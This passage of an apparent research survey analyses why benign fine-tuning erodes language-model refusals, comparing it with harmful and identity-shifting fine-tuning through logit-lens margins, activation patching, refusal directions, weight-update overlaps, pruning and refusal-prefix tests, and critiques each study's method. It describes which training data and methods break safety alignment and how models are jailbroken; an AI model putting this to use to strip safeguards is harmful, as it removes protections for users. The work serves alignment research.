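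High sensitivity can't explain why the aligned model was so easy to break, because the model was less sensitive when benign training began than it had been before its safety training. Its sensitivity rose during the same benign training that broke its refusals. This increase might make the model more vulnerable to further training.

Guo and colleagues' estimate of Fisher information is also flawed because it always uses the refusal, whereas Fisher information averages over the outputs the model would produce. In the two-output example, this replaces p(1 − p) with (1 − p)². Suppose fine-tuning takes the model from refusing 99% of the time to refusing 1% of the time. The true Fisher information is about 0.01 in both cases, but the refusal-only estimate rises nearly 10,000-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.98, because the model now rarely refuses.

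Part of the 11.2-fold rise may therefore be just another measure of the model's lost refusals. The rise for science may have been small because the model still answered most of the science questions correctly. The earlier hundredfold drop has a similar explanation. The 100 harmful requests came from the set that Guo and colleagues had used for safety training, so the aligned model had probably become almost certain to refuse them.

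The estimate fell in the middle layers but rose in the last ones. Lost refusals alone would not obviously cause this pattern, so it is some evidence that benign training changed the late layers' role in refusal. The concentration in a few directions is weaker evidence, because GPT-4o's refusals probably resemble each other much more than answers to science questions do. A fairer control would use harmless answers that are as repetitive as the refusals.

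### A refusal signal that compliance overtakes

Guo and colleagues next used the logit lens to follow refusal and compliance through the layers. They took the state from which the model predicts the first token of its response, and calculated a margin after each layer:

m = (highest logit among refusal tokens) − (highest logit among compliance tokens)

In the aligned model, the refusal logit grows through the late layers until it exceeds the compliance logit. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal logit still rises through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit rises earlier and reaches a higher value, and the refusal logit never exceeds it.

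The surviving preference for refusal openings is the study's best evidence for suppression because, as with the identity-shifted Llama-2, it is more likely than a working probe to reflect what the model learned in safety training.

But the margin covers only the first token, which can be misleading after harmful training. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, a Qwen coding model fine-tuned on harmful code still gave an opening refusal a probability above 0.9 on 32 of 110 harmful requests. In 22 of those 32 cases, it started to refuse and then produced harmful content. Two models could therefore have the same first-token margin and differ greatly in safety.

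A pruning experiment provides separate evidence that benign training gives the model access to an ability it already had. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* compared ordinary models with versions that had weights involved in generating harmful responses pruned. After fine-tuning on Dolly, harmfulness on StrongREJECT was 0.300 for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and 0.036 for the pruned one. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5-14B (0.204 and 0.083) and smaller again for Qwen2.5-32B (0.224 and 0.153). At least in Llama, most of the harmful output after benign training seems to depend on weights that could already produce it. The experiment gives little information about how much of the refusal mechanism remains.

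### What a last-layer patch can prove

To test cause and effect, Guo and colleagues copied internal states from the aligned model into the benignly fine-tuned one. They patched one layer at a time, only at the position that predicts the first response token, and measured how much of the lost margin came back:

effect = (margin after the patch − fine-tuned margin) / (aligned margin − fine-tuned margin)

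An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the aligned model's margin. At the last layer the effect was 0.969. Patching in the other direction, from the fine-tuned model into the aligned one, turned the aligned model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the last layer's computation is the main cause of the change in behaviour.

The 96.9% is much weaker evidence for this than it looks. After the last layer, the model only normalises the state and multiplies it by the final matrix to get the token scores, so copying the last-layer state comes close to copying the answer. If benign training had damaged only layer 5, the aligned model's last-layer state would still encode a refusal, and patching it in would still restore nearly all of the margin. Damage at any other layer would give the same result. The missing 3.1% probably reflects fine-tuning's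 small changes to the normalisation and the final matrix.

In their patching experiments on harmfully trained models, Lee and colleagues use the last-layer patch only as an upper bound for judging patches at earlier layers. The reverse patch also doesn't show where fine-tuning did its damage, because disrupting the last layer can evidently break refusal even in a model that nobody has fine-tuned further. When Lee and colleagues removed the refusal direction from aligned models in the last layer alone, the models stopped refusing.

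Patches at earlier layers are more informative. Guo and colleagues found that the effect of patching grew with depth and became dominant only at the last layer. If patching in an aligned state from the middle of the network restores little refusal, the fine-tuned layers above it must be turning that state into compliance, which would be evidence of damage in the later layers.

But they patched only one position. Attention in later layers also reads from the other positions in the prompt, which still held the fine-tuned model's own states. A weak effect in the middle layers could mean that refusal depends on information at those positions.

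Lee and colleagues avoided this by replacing the states at every position. In their harmfully trained Llama-3.1-8B, refusals returned starting at about layer 15 of 32. Taken at face value, these results show that harmful training breaks refusal in the first half of the network and benign training breaks it near the end, roughly as the hypothesis predicts.

But the two experiments differ in too many ways to support that comparison. Guo and colleagues trained all the weights and measured the margin at one token, whereas Lee and colleagues used LoRA on the attention matrices and counted refusals. The layer where harmful training breaks refusal also depends on which weights are trained. Even a successful patch of the whole state doesn't show which part mattered. When Lee and colleagues restored only the refusal direction in the damaged layers of Llama-3.1-8B, few refusals came back.

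### Noticing harm and deciding to comply

If benign training leaves the refusal signal in place, the model should still represent harmful requests as harmful. Researchers can test this because Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in 2025. When they removed the template text that follows the request, models refused far less often, which suggests that refusal is often determined while the model processes that text.

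Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more across categories of risk than the refusal direction does. They suggest this may be why training a model to accept harmful requests in one category can weaken its safety in others, because the training acts on a representation of refusal that all the categories share. The same idea could explain why training on Alpaca, which isn't about any kind of harm, weakens refusals in many categories at once.

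Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, applied this distinction to benign fine-tuning. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and defined two directions:

- The harmfulness direction is the difference between the model's average states on harmless and harmful prompts, at the last token of the prompt.
- The compliance direction is the difference between its average states over harmful answers and over refusals to the same prompts.

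The compliance and harmfulness directions were almost at right angles in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's states on a set of harmful prompts before and after benign fine-tuning. From the middle layers onward, the states moved considerably along the compliance direction but only slightly along the harmfulness direction, towards the harmless end. When plotted, harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate groups. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still recognises harm but has become more compliant.

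That agrees with the logit-lens result, but the two movements are hard to compare because the directions come from different tokens and different contrasts. A fair comparison would measure the first movement as a share of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, and the second as a share of the gap between refusing and complying.

The separate groups may also reflect mostly the words in the prompts. Lee and colleagues found that a classifier using only word frequencies could separate AdvBench's harmful prompts from Alpaca's with an AUC of 0.992. Zhang and colleagues also took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, but their harmful ones came from another dataset. When Lee and colleagues used more closely matched prompts, word frequencies alone still achieved an AUC of 0.834 to 0.846. They also found that base models keep harmful and harmless prompts apart without any safety training.

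The compliance direction has better support because it predicts which benign examples will weaken safety. Zhang and colleagues used it to score benign examples before any fine-tuning. Training on the high-scoring examples significantly weakened safety, while training on the low-scoring ones largely preserved it. However, the direction may partly reflect harmful content, since it contrasts refusals with answers that are both compliant and harmful.

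Experiments in *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a forum post, suggest that steering is a better test than separation. Adding harmfulness directions from late in pretraining to the aligned version of OLMo, an open model, had only modest effects. Directions from after pretraining steered it much more effectively. So training after pretraining apparently changes how strongly harmfulness affects behaviour, as well as whether the model represents it. If benign fine-tuning only suppresses safety, steering a fine-tuned model along the harmfulness direction should still make it more likely to refuse.

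### Audio models with a frozen encoder

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) studies models that take spoken input. An encoder turns the recording into numerical features, which a language model uses to write a response. Roh and colleagues froze the encoder and fine-tuned only the language model, using LoRA and harmless spoken questions.

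Kimi-Audio's ASR on spoken AdvBench requests rose the most, from 4.62% to 87.12%, after training on the quarter of the questions whose wording was closest to harmful prompts. Training on a random quarter raised it to only 5.38%. In another run, Qwen2.5-Omni's ASR rose from 0.19% to 30.09% while its accuracy on a reasoning test went from 59.5% to 60.2%. This is clearer evidence of a loss specific to safety than the Llama results, where general knowledge also declined.

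Roh and colleagues measured the internal refusal signal in two of the models. They subtracted the original model's average state on harmful requests it answered from its average state on those it refused, then tracked how strongly later states pointed in that direction. When they trained Audio Flamingo 3 on a selected quarter of the questions, the signal at layer 26 fell from about 186 to 34, and the attack success rate rose from 7.7% to 20.2%. With three quarters of the questions, the signal fell to 8 and the attack success rate reached 32.1%.

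Training on written transcripts of the same selected quarter left the signal nearly intact, and the attack success rate fell to 2.1%. The content and the trainable weights were the same, so the form of the input must have made the difference. But all the harmful test requests were spoken, and training on text may have had less effect on how the model handles speech. In Qwen2.5-Omni, text training usually did more damage than audio training.

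Roh and colleagues say that their fine-tuned models still detect harmful content but stop refusing it. But the frozen encoder guarantees only that the language model receives the same features as before. Recognising that a spoken request is harmful presumably happens largely inside the language model, which did change, and they didn't probe it for harmfulness. They also say that in text models, by contrast, fine-tuning overwrites both detection and refusal, but *DataShield* and Guo and colleagues found otherwise.

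The refusal signal in Qwen2.5-Omni is doubtful because the original model answered only one of the 520 harmful requests, so the direction compares 519 refusals with a single answer. The signal fell by 88% after audio training, from about 310 to 37, and to 42 after text training, but ASR was higher after text training (16.4% against 9.4%). In the harmfully trained Llama-3.1 in *RefusalGuard*, ASR had reached 41% when the refusal signal was down by only about a third. The size of the drop is evidently a poor guide to how much safety a model has lost, at least when the models and directions differ.

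### Benign, harmful and identity-shifting training compared

The table compares the internal measurements for the three kinds of training. A dash means that none of these studies made the measurement.

| Measure | Benign | Harmful | Identity-shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model's harmfulness direction or probe, applied after fine-tuning | Slight shift towards "harmless" (Zhang and colleagues) | AUC of 0.750 to 0.995 in six models (Lee and colleagues); sharp drop after layer 19 in Llama-2 (Leong and colleagues) | Almost unchanged in Llama-2 (Leong and colleagues) |
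| Refusal and compliance tokens | Refusal still rises, but compliance overtakes it (Guo and colleagues) | Refusal down 7.0, compliance up 4.1 (Leong and colleagues) | Refusal down 3.9, compliance up 3.9 (Leong and colleagues) |
| Separation of harmful and harmless requests, measured afresh | Clear in plots (Zhang and colleagues) | AUC above 0.97 (*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*) | — |
| Patching in the aligned model's states | 96.9% of the margin at the last layer, one position (Guo and colleagues) | 77–91% of requests refused at layer 15, all positions (Lee and colleagues) | — |
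| Strength of the refusal signal | Down 82–96% in Audio Flamingo 3 (Roh and colleagues) | Down 32% in Llama-3.1 (*RefusalGuard*) | — |
| Sharpness of the last layer for refusal | Up 11.2-fold (Guo and colleagues) | — | — |

Only the first two measures cover all three kinds of training. The next three cover benign and harmful training, and the last covers benign training alone. None of the comparisons matches the benignly and adversarially trained models on attack success rate, and most also involve different models.

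On the second measure, benign training looks more like identity-shifting than like harmful training. After benign or identity-shifting training, the layers below the output still push towards refusal, but a stronger push towards compliance overrides them. Harmful training also weakened the refusal signal itself. This again suggests that harmful content may matter more than hostile intent. The match between benign and identity-shifting training is only approximate, because Guo and colleagues tracked the total signal after each layer, while Leong and colleagues measured changes in the final scores and the contributions of individual blocks.

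The last layer's MLP stands out in all three cases. It sharpened 11.2-fold after benign training, and it contributed most to the shift towards compliance in both of Leong and colleagues' models. This could reflect a shared mechanism, but the last MLP also adds directly to the state that determines the token scores, so it would probably stand out on these measures whatever had gone wrong earlier in the network.

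Zhao and colleagues and most later probe studies also found continued recognition of harm after harmful training, so it doesn't distinguish benign from harmful training either.

Researchers could make a much better comparison by applying Lee and colleagues' patching method to benign, harmful and identity-shifting versions of one model, with the same weights trainable and the same attack success rate. If refusals returned at about layer 15 in all three, benign damage probably only appears to be late because of how Guo and colleagues trained and patched their model. If the benign and identity-shifting versions recovered only near the last layer, that would be strong evidence that harmful training breaks refusal at a different point.

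## Do both kinds of training pull the weights the same way?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find that benign fine-tuning moves a model partly in the same direction as harmful fine-tuning. It is less clear how much of this shared movement relates to safety, because any two rounds of training on questions and answers have a lot in common.

The hypothesis predicts that adversarial fine-tuning moves the weights more directly against the change made by safety training than benign fine-tuning does. Most of the evidence is about fine-tuning on harmful data, and few studies have examined how identity-shifting fine-tuning changes the weights.

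### Comparing two updates

Researchers usually compare the directions of two changes to the weights, u and v, by their cosine:

cos(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the changes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and safety training moved them from (0, 0) to (0, 3). Reversing that training means moving straight down. Benign training then changes the weights by (4, −3), which has length 5, so its cosine with the downward direction is 3/5, or 0.6. Harmful training instead changes them by (1, −3), with a cosine of about 0.95. Both updates completely undo the safety training, but the benign one also moves a long way sideways to learn its task. The projection, which is the distance moved in the chosen direction, is 3 in both cases. The cosine is lower for benign training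 because it measures that distance as a share of the update's total length.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between them typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so even 0.3 is far above chance. But exceeding chance is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because training doesn't move a model's weights at random.

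### Sliding back

One explanation for benign erosion is that safety training comes late and changes the model only slightly, so almost any further training lets it revert towards its earlier behaviour. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, argue that large early training phases create dominant patterns of behaviour, and that alignment moves the model only slightly away from them. They suggest that the same tendency to revert explains why unlearned capabilities can come back.

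To test this, they used the model's training history to define a reversion direction, which points back towards the earlier behaviour, and tracked how the model's internal representations drifted during further fine-tuning. The cosine between the drift and the reversion direction was 0.429 after the first update and 0.647 by step 20, when about 42% of the drift's squared length lay along the reversion direction. All 24 measurements were above the 99th percentile for random directions.

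They also blocked movement along the reversion direction during training. At step 100 the cosine was −0.211 instead of 0.648, and harmfulness was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, with little loss of task performance. This is causal evidence that the direction matters. However, blocking alone should have left the cosine near zero. The negative value means the model moved somewhat away from its earlier behaviour, which may account for part of the drop in harmfulness.

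Poppi and Lukas don't claim that this is the only safety direction or that they observed the dominant pattern itself. The comparison with random directions is fairly weak, because a model's internal states vary much more along some directions than others, and unrelated changes can share those directions. A better baseline would be the drift from harmless training that leaves refusals intact.

The experiments used harmless training data and measured representations, not weights. If the account is right, harmful data should move the model in the same direction, probably faster, but the experiments didn't test that.

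### Does the training data matter to the rebound?

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory in which part of the pull doesn't depend on the answers in the training data. Let S be the probability that the model gives an aligned response. Let P⁺ be its distribution over tokens when the response is aligned, P⁻ the distribution when it isn't, and p the distribution in the training answers. For a one-token response, and ignoring how training on one request affects others, the change in S is proportional to S(1 − S)(R + D), where

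R = −S Σᵥ P⁺(v)² + (1 − S) Σᵥ P⁻(v)²

D = Σᵥ [P⁺(v) − P⁻(v)] p(v)

Huang and colleagues call R the rebound force and D the driving force. Suppose the model refuses 95% of the time and its harmful answers are spread evenly over four opening tokens. If every refusal begins with the same token, R is −0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.25, or about −0.94. If refusals are also spread evenly over four opening tokens, R is only about −0.23, so repetitive refusals should be easier to undo.

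R isn't really a separate force acting on the model, so we can't conclude that benign and harmful data both meet the same rebound, with harmful data adding a strong push of its own through D. If the model trains on samples of its own output, p matches its current distribution, D exactly cancels R, and on average nothing changes. R also contains no information about pretraining, so it weakens whichever behaviour currently dominates, whether or not the model behaved differently before. In the full theory, the rebound also depends on how strongly training on one request affects another, which will differ between recipes and requests for malware.

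The experiments do show a weakness that leaves models vulnerable to both kinds of data. Huang and colleagues trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to refuse, using four sets of refusals that ranged from one fixed template to a variety of styles. They then fine-tuned the models on either harmful answers or the benign Alpaca dataset. In both cases, models with more repetitive refusals lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same safety rate.

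The Alpaca result is harder to interpret because all the models had already trained on Alpaca, to learn to follow instructions, before their safety training. Elsewhere in the study, Huang and colleagues found that models adapt faster to data they have trained on before. A harmless dataset that the models had never seen would better test whether *any* further training causes a rebound. Huang and colleagues also inferred the two forces from the models' behaviour, because measuring them directly in a large model isn't feasible.

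### Why an update might not stay at right angles to safety

If refusals depend on only a few directions in the weights, unrelated training should barely change the weights along them. In a model with a billion weights and 100 such directions, a random update would on average have only a ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to explain why benign training still does so much damage to safety.

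They distinguish between two ways of reaching the sensitive directions. Training that directly targets safety-related behaviour moves along them from the first step. Other training may start at right angles to them but curve towards them later, because the gradient changes as the weights change. After training for time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t g + (t²/2) H g

where g is the gradient at the start and H describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, H g may have one.

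A two-weight example shows how this works. Suppose the task needs weight x and refusals depend on weight y. Both start at zero, and the training loss is −x − cxy, with c positive. While x is zero, changing y doesn't affect the loss, so training at first changes only x. Once x has grown, increasing y also reduces the loss. Early in training, x grows roughly as t and y as ct²/2. If the damage to safety is proportional to y², it grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen. If harmful data instead pushed y from the start, y would grow as t and the damage as t², so doubling the time would multiply the damage by four.

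On this account, fine-tuning on benign data moves the weights along a curved path into the region that harmful data moves them into directly. Springer and colleagues prove that the damage must grow at least this fast early in training if the curvature points strongly enough into the sensitive directions. But they didn't measure whether it does for real datasets, because the calculation requires too much computation for language models. Their claim that erosion is inevitable therefore depends on an untested condition. It also fits poorly with their own results for Llama-3.2-3B trained with LoRA, where mean harmfulness was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after fine-tuning on SAMSum or GSM8K.

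Benign updates also probably don't usually start at right angles to safety. In *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2 on Alpaca and compared the direction in the weights that reduces the loss on Alpaca with the direction that makes harmful answers more likely and refusals less likely. The cosine between the two was above 0.3 in many layers and at many stages of training. The loss on harmful answers also fell as the model learned Alpaca.

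That is much larger than the 0.05 that He and colleagues reported between lists and harmful data. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues' second direction also points away from refusals. Alpaca answers and harmful answers are both answers, so the cosine may mostly reflect learning to answer rather than anything about harm. Either way, the direct overlap in this case seems large enough for Alpaca to erode safety even if curvature has no effect. Curvature could still matter for examples without much conflict, which Guo and colleagues argue can erode safety too.

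### Similar harm with different overlap

Springer and colleagues also measured how much of each finished update lay in the sensitive directions. They estimated these directions from 100 safe responses and gave each update a score:

overlap = Δᵀ F Δ

Here Δ is the compressed update, and F is the Fisher information matrix for the safe responses. The table shows the mean harmfulness of two small models on the five-point scale after full fine-tuning, and how the overlap scores compared.

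| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | not applicable |
| SAMSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | low |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | low |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | low |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected by He and colleagues' method | 3.68 | 3.70 | not clearly above the low group |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | high |
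| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | high |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | high |

Springer and colleagues call the selected Alpaca examples and both kinds of bad advice "seemingly benign" and conclude that overlap predicts which data is dangerous. But bad medical advice is harmful content, even if the requests are innocent. If the datasets are grouped by content, overlap is high for all the harmful data and low for all the harmless data, including the Alpaca examples that did as much damage as bad medical advice.

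This is some of the best evidence that the two kinds of training move the weights in different directions, because it compares models that were about equally harmful after training. Springer and colleagues suggest that the Alpaca result may instead reflect noise from the compression or the variety of Alpaca's topics. The size of the updates could also explain it, since the score quadruples if an update doubles in length, and a hundred Alpaca examples may have moved the weights less than the advice datasets did. Dividing each score by the squared length of the update would remove this problem. With LoRA, the overlap score no longer clearly tracked harmfulness for any group of data.

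### Drift towards harmful models

A more direct test is to measure how harmful training changes a model's weights and then check whether benign training moves them in the same direction. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* defines a "danger direction" as the change in the weights when a model is trained on harmful answers, and a safety direction as the change when it is trained to prefer safe ones. Moving a model's weights along the danger direction steadily reduced its safety, and moving them along the safety direction increased it.

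The study then followed Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. The projection of its drift onto two danger directions built from different harmful datasets rose steadily, while the projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero. A safety score fell from about 5 to below 1 during the same training.

This fits the idea that benign data moves the weights in a similar direction to harmful data, but the training method may be a confound. Both danger directions came from supervised fine-tuning, the same method as the Dolly training, while the safety direction came from preference training. Learning to imitate any set of written answers may change the weights in some common way, which alone would give Dolly a positive projection onto the danger directions. A third direction, built by supervised training on refusals, would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of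 harmful data.

The safety score fell only from 5 to 4 while the projection rose from 0 to 6. Most of the drop came later, when the drift towards danger had slowed. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* attributes this to a safe region around the aligned model, within which moderate changes do little harm. That is plausible, but movement in some other direction could also have caused the later drop, and the projection doesn't measure what share of the total movement was towards danger.

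The same method can score individual training examples. For each weight matrix, it takes the update that one example would cause, scales it to length 1, and subtracts its projection onto the safety direction from its projection onto the danger direction. The example's risk score is the sum of these differences. Without the scaling, examples with short answers tend to get high scores even when they do little damage. The scores predicted the risk of benign examples across several models, and scores computed with LoRA also worked for full fine-tuning. This makes it less likely that the danger directions capture only the training method, since all the ranked examples would share that method.

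The near-zero projection onto the safety direction doesn't refute the reversion account, although reversion might seem to predict a negative value. The safety direction came from additional safety training of Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to refuse, so it may differ from the change that first taught the model to refuse.

### Are harmful updates the reverse of safety updates?

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, looked at the gradient from training on a single refusal. They broke the gradient for each weight matrix into separate directions, with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on in descending order, and calculated the share of its energy in the strongest k:

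share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all σᵢ²)

The strongest 20 directions held 92% of the energy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 86% and 95% on three other models. Different refusals also gave similar gradients. On Llama-3.1, the gradients for three general refusals overlapped with the average gradient of a larger safety set by 0.83 to 0.88, where 1 is complete overlap.

Zhang and colleagues say that these main directions are nearly opposite to the gradients of harmful examples, and use this to explain how training on one refusal restored safety after both harmful and benign fine-tuning. They don't report a cosine similarity. Near-opposition is almost guaranteed for harmful data. If a model can only refuse a request or comply with it, any change that makes refusal more likely makes compliance less likely by the same amount. This reasoning doesn't apply to benign data, such as a request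 for a packing list, so how far benign gradients oppose refusals has to be measured.

The concentration in 20 directions is also less distinctive than it sounds. Each token adds only one direction to a weight matrix's gradient, so a short answer on any subject tends to have a concentrated gradient.

The same correction worked after both benign and adversarial fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that they moved the weights the same way, because enough safety training can restore refusals no matter what weakened them.

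### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no set of directions in the weights specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models, which makes the results above harder to interpret. They took the difference in weights between each base model and its aligned version and extracted the strongest directions of that change. They then trained the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and measured how much of each update lay in those directions.

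The share was about the same for both kinds of data as it was for random directions. But the strongest directions had an unusually large effect on behaviour. Keeping only the part of the maths update that lay in them improved the model's maths more than keeping an equally large random part, and keeping the same part of the harmful update made the model more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions help with learning in general and aren't specific to safety.

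They next trained models on a data mixture that was 20% harmful and removed the strongest alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together. The test was fairly mild, since the mixture had raised mean harmfulness on Qwen2.5-7B only from 1.30 to 1.96 out of 5.

Their last comparison of weights comes closest to the question of this section. They took the main directions of two updates, collected them in matrices Q₁ and Q₂ with k₁ and k₂ columns, and computed

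overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀ Q₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. The result is 0 if the two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 if one set contains the other. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance. In the aligned models, the largest overlap was between the maths update and the harmful one, not between the harmful update and the reversal of alignment.

So benign and harmful training change the weights in similar places. But this measure ignores sign, so two exactly opposite updates would have an overlap of 1 despite a cosine of −1. The result therefore can't show that training on maths and training on harmful answers pull the weights the same way along the directions they share. It does count somewhat against the simplest version of the reversion account, in which both updates should mainly resemble alignment run backwards.

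### Compact weights for harmful answers

A finding by Orgad and colleagues in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* seems at first to contradict this. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights (40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model) greatly reduced its harmful answers, even when the researchers used jailbreaks to get past its refusals.

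They estimated the effect of setting each weight W to zero by multiplying W by the gradient of the loss on harmful answers. A strongly negative result means that the model would be less likely to produce those answers without that weight. They set the weights with strongly negative results to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary Alpaca answers. The models kept most of their general abilities, but followed instructions less well and refused too often. Removing weights chosen using malware examples also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer depend on some of the same weights.

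The two studies conflict only if Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion covers every possible set of directions. Changes confined to 40,000 particular weights form a linear subspace, and Orgad and colleagues found one such subspace that matters much more for harmful answers than for most other tasks. They searched weight by weight and discarded the weights that ordinary answers needed. Ponkshe and colleagues instead searched among the largest directions of whole updates, where a few scattered weights would hardly show up. Safety training could easily share its largest directions with everything else and still leave a small set of weights that matters mainly for harmful answers.

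Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for what makes a model safe, whereas Orgad and colleagues looked for what lets it write a harmful answer once it has stopped refusing. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why the requests were dangerous. The pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, because a model with only those weights would not work at all.

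Safety training seems to make these weights easier to separate. The separation grew gradually across successive versions of OLMo-3-7B during alignment, especially after preference training. It was also greater in aligned versions of Llama and Qwen than in their base versions.

After benign fine-tuning on Dolly, the pruned Llama-3.1-8B remained almost harmless, whereas harmful fine-tuning largely restored the pruned models' ability to give harmful answers. This isn't surprising, since harmful examples contain the answers that pruning suppressed, but it does show that the two kinds of training can have different effects, at least in Llama.

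### How to compare the updates directly

Fine-tuning on benign data probably moves the weights partly in the same direction as fine-tuning on harmful data. The Dolly trajectory and the Alpaca gradients both suggest this, and the risk scores would be hard to explain if the shared direction had nothing to do with safety. The two kinds of training are much less likely to bring the weights to the same point. Harmful training also teaches a model to write harmful answers, and the selected Alpaca examples led to similar harmfulness with less apparent overlap with the safety-sensitive directions.

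A direct comparison would again need copies of one aligned model fine-tuned on benign, harmful and identity-shifting data, matched on attack success rate and trainable weights. It would also need the model's base version and a control fine-tuned on harmless data that leaves refusals intact, to show how much any two updates have in common. With LoRA, researchers should compare the products BA rather than B and A separately, because different pairs of B and A can produce the same change to the model.

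They could then split the benign update Δ_B into a part that lies along the harmful update Δ_H and a remainder:

Δ_B = [⟨Δ_B, Δ_H⟩ / ‖Δ_H‖²] Δ_H + remainder

If adding only the remainder to the aligned model teaches the task and leaves refusals intact, while adding only the part along Δ_H erodes them, then benign training erodes refusals by moving the weights in the harmful direction. If the remainder erodes refusals just as much, benign training can erode them without moving the weights in that direction. Repeating the split with the direction from the aligned model back to its base version would test whether benign training erodes refusals by undoing alignment. It would also show whether harmful training moves the weights back toward the base model or in a different direction.

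## Do refusal prefixes and safety prompts work equally well in both cases?

If fine-tuning only suppresses a model's safety, adding a few words of text might restore it without changing the weights. Researchers have tried this in two ways. A refusal prefix is the start of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", that the researcher writes at the beginning of the model's answer for the model to continue. A safety prompt is an instruction to be safe that comes before the user's request. The suppression hypothesis predicts that both will work better after benign fine-tuning than after adversarial fine-tuning.

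### What a refusal prefix measures

A model can give harmful content after opening with a refusal, or it can skip the refusal altogether. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, write the total probability of a harmful answer to a harmful request as

P(harm) = P(harm | refusal) × P(refusal) + P(harm | no refusal) × P(no refusal)

where "refusal" means that the answer opens with one. A refusal prefix sets P(refusal) to 1, so only P(harm | refusal) is left.

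Suppose two fine-tuned models each open with a refusal 10% of the time and give harmful content after 90% of their other openings. The first gives harmful content after 5% of its refusals, and the second after 80%. Their attack success rates (ASRs) are similar, at about 82% and 89%. With a refusal prefix, which makes every response open with a refusal, the rates are 5% and 80%.

### Benign fine-tuning and the base-model control

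Guo and colleagues tried the prefix "I'm sorry" on the two safer versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples. The prefix lowered the attack success rate from 85.70% to 34.85% in the version with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.60% to 2.12% in the version with about 10,000. They argue that a fixed prefix contains no knowledge about safety, so the model must still have had that knowledge.

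A refusal prefix works even on models that never had safety training. Qi and colleagues tested five prefixes on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. They attribute this to pretraining, where a model learns that text beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. A model could therefore lose everything it learned in safety training and still look mostly safe after a refusal prefix.

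The wording of the prefix also matters a lot. "I apologize" left 14.4% of the Llama-2 base model's responses harmful, but "I apologize, but I cannot" left only 2.1%. Guo and colleagues' prefix, "I'm sorry", is closer to the weaker one, since it also apologises without refusing. Their model with 256 extra refusals produced harmful responses more often than the 14.4% base-model rate, and the one with 10,000 did so less often, though the models and judges differ.

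The gap between Guo and colleagues' own two models is better evidence that some effect of the earlier safety training survived. Both models had the same prefix, judge and Alpaca training, and differed only in that earlier safety training. If benign fine-tuning had removed everything the extra refusals taught, the two models should have responded to the prefix about equally. But what survived may be quite narrow. If many of the extra refusals open with "I'm sorry", the prefix may simply have led the model to complete a stock sentence it had seen thousands of times.

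### The same prefix after three kinds of training

Kazdan and colleagues provide the fairest comparison, because they used the same prefix and judge for all three kinds of training. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 5,000 examples in each run. The ordinary data came from HelpSteer, a public set of requests and answers. For the identity-shifting data, they added an obedient identity to the system prompt and the start of each answer in HelpSteer examples, so the two datasets otherwise had much the same content. The harmful data came from a separate set. They then put "I'm sorry I cannot" at the start of every answer to the HEx-PHI requests, and GPT-4o judged the results.

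| Training | ASR without a prefix | Answers that open with a refusal | Harmful after a refusal | Harmful after another opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87.0% |
| Ordinary | 47% | not reported | 7.6% | not reported |
| Identity-shifting | 73% | 17.3% | 5% | 87.3% |
| Harmful | 96% | 3.7% | 78% | 97.3% |

Identity-shifting training changed almost nothing except how often the model opened with a refusal. When it did refuse, it kept refusing nearly as reliably as the aligned model. Harmful training also made the model follow most of its refusals with harmful content.

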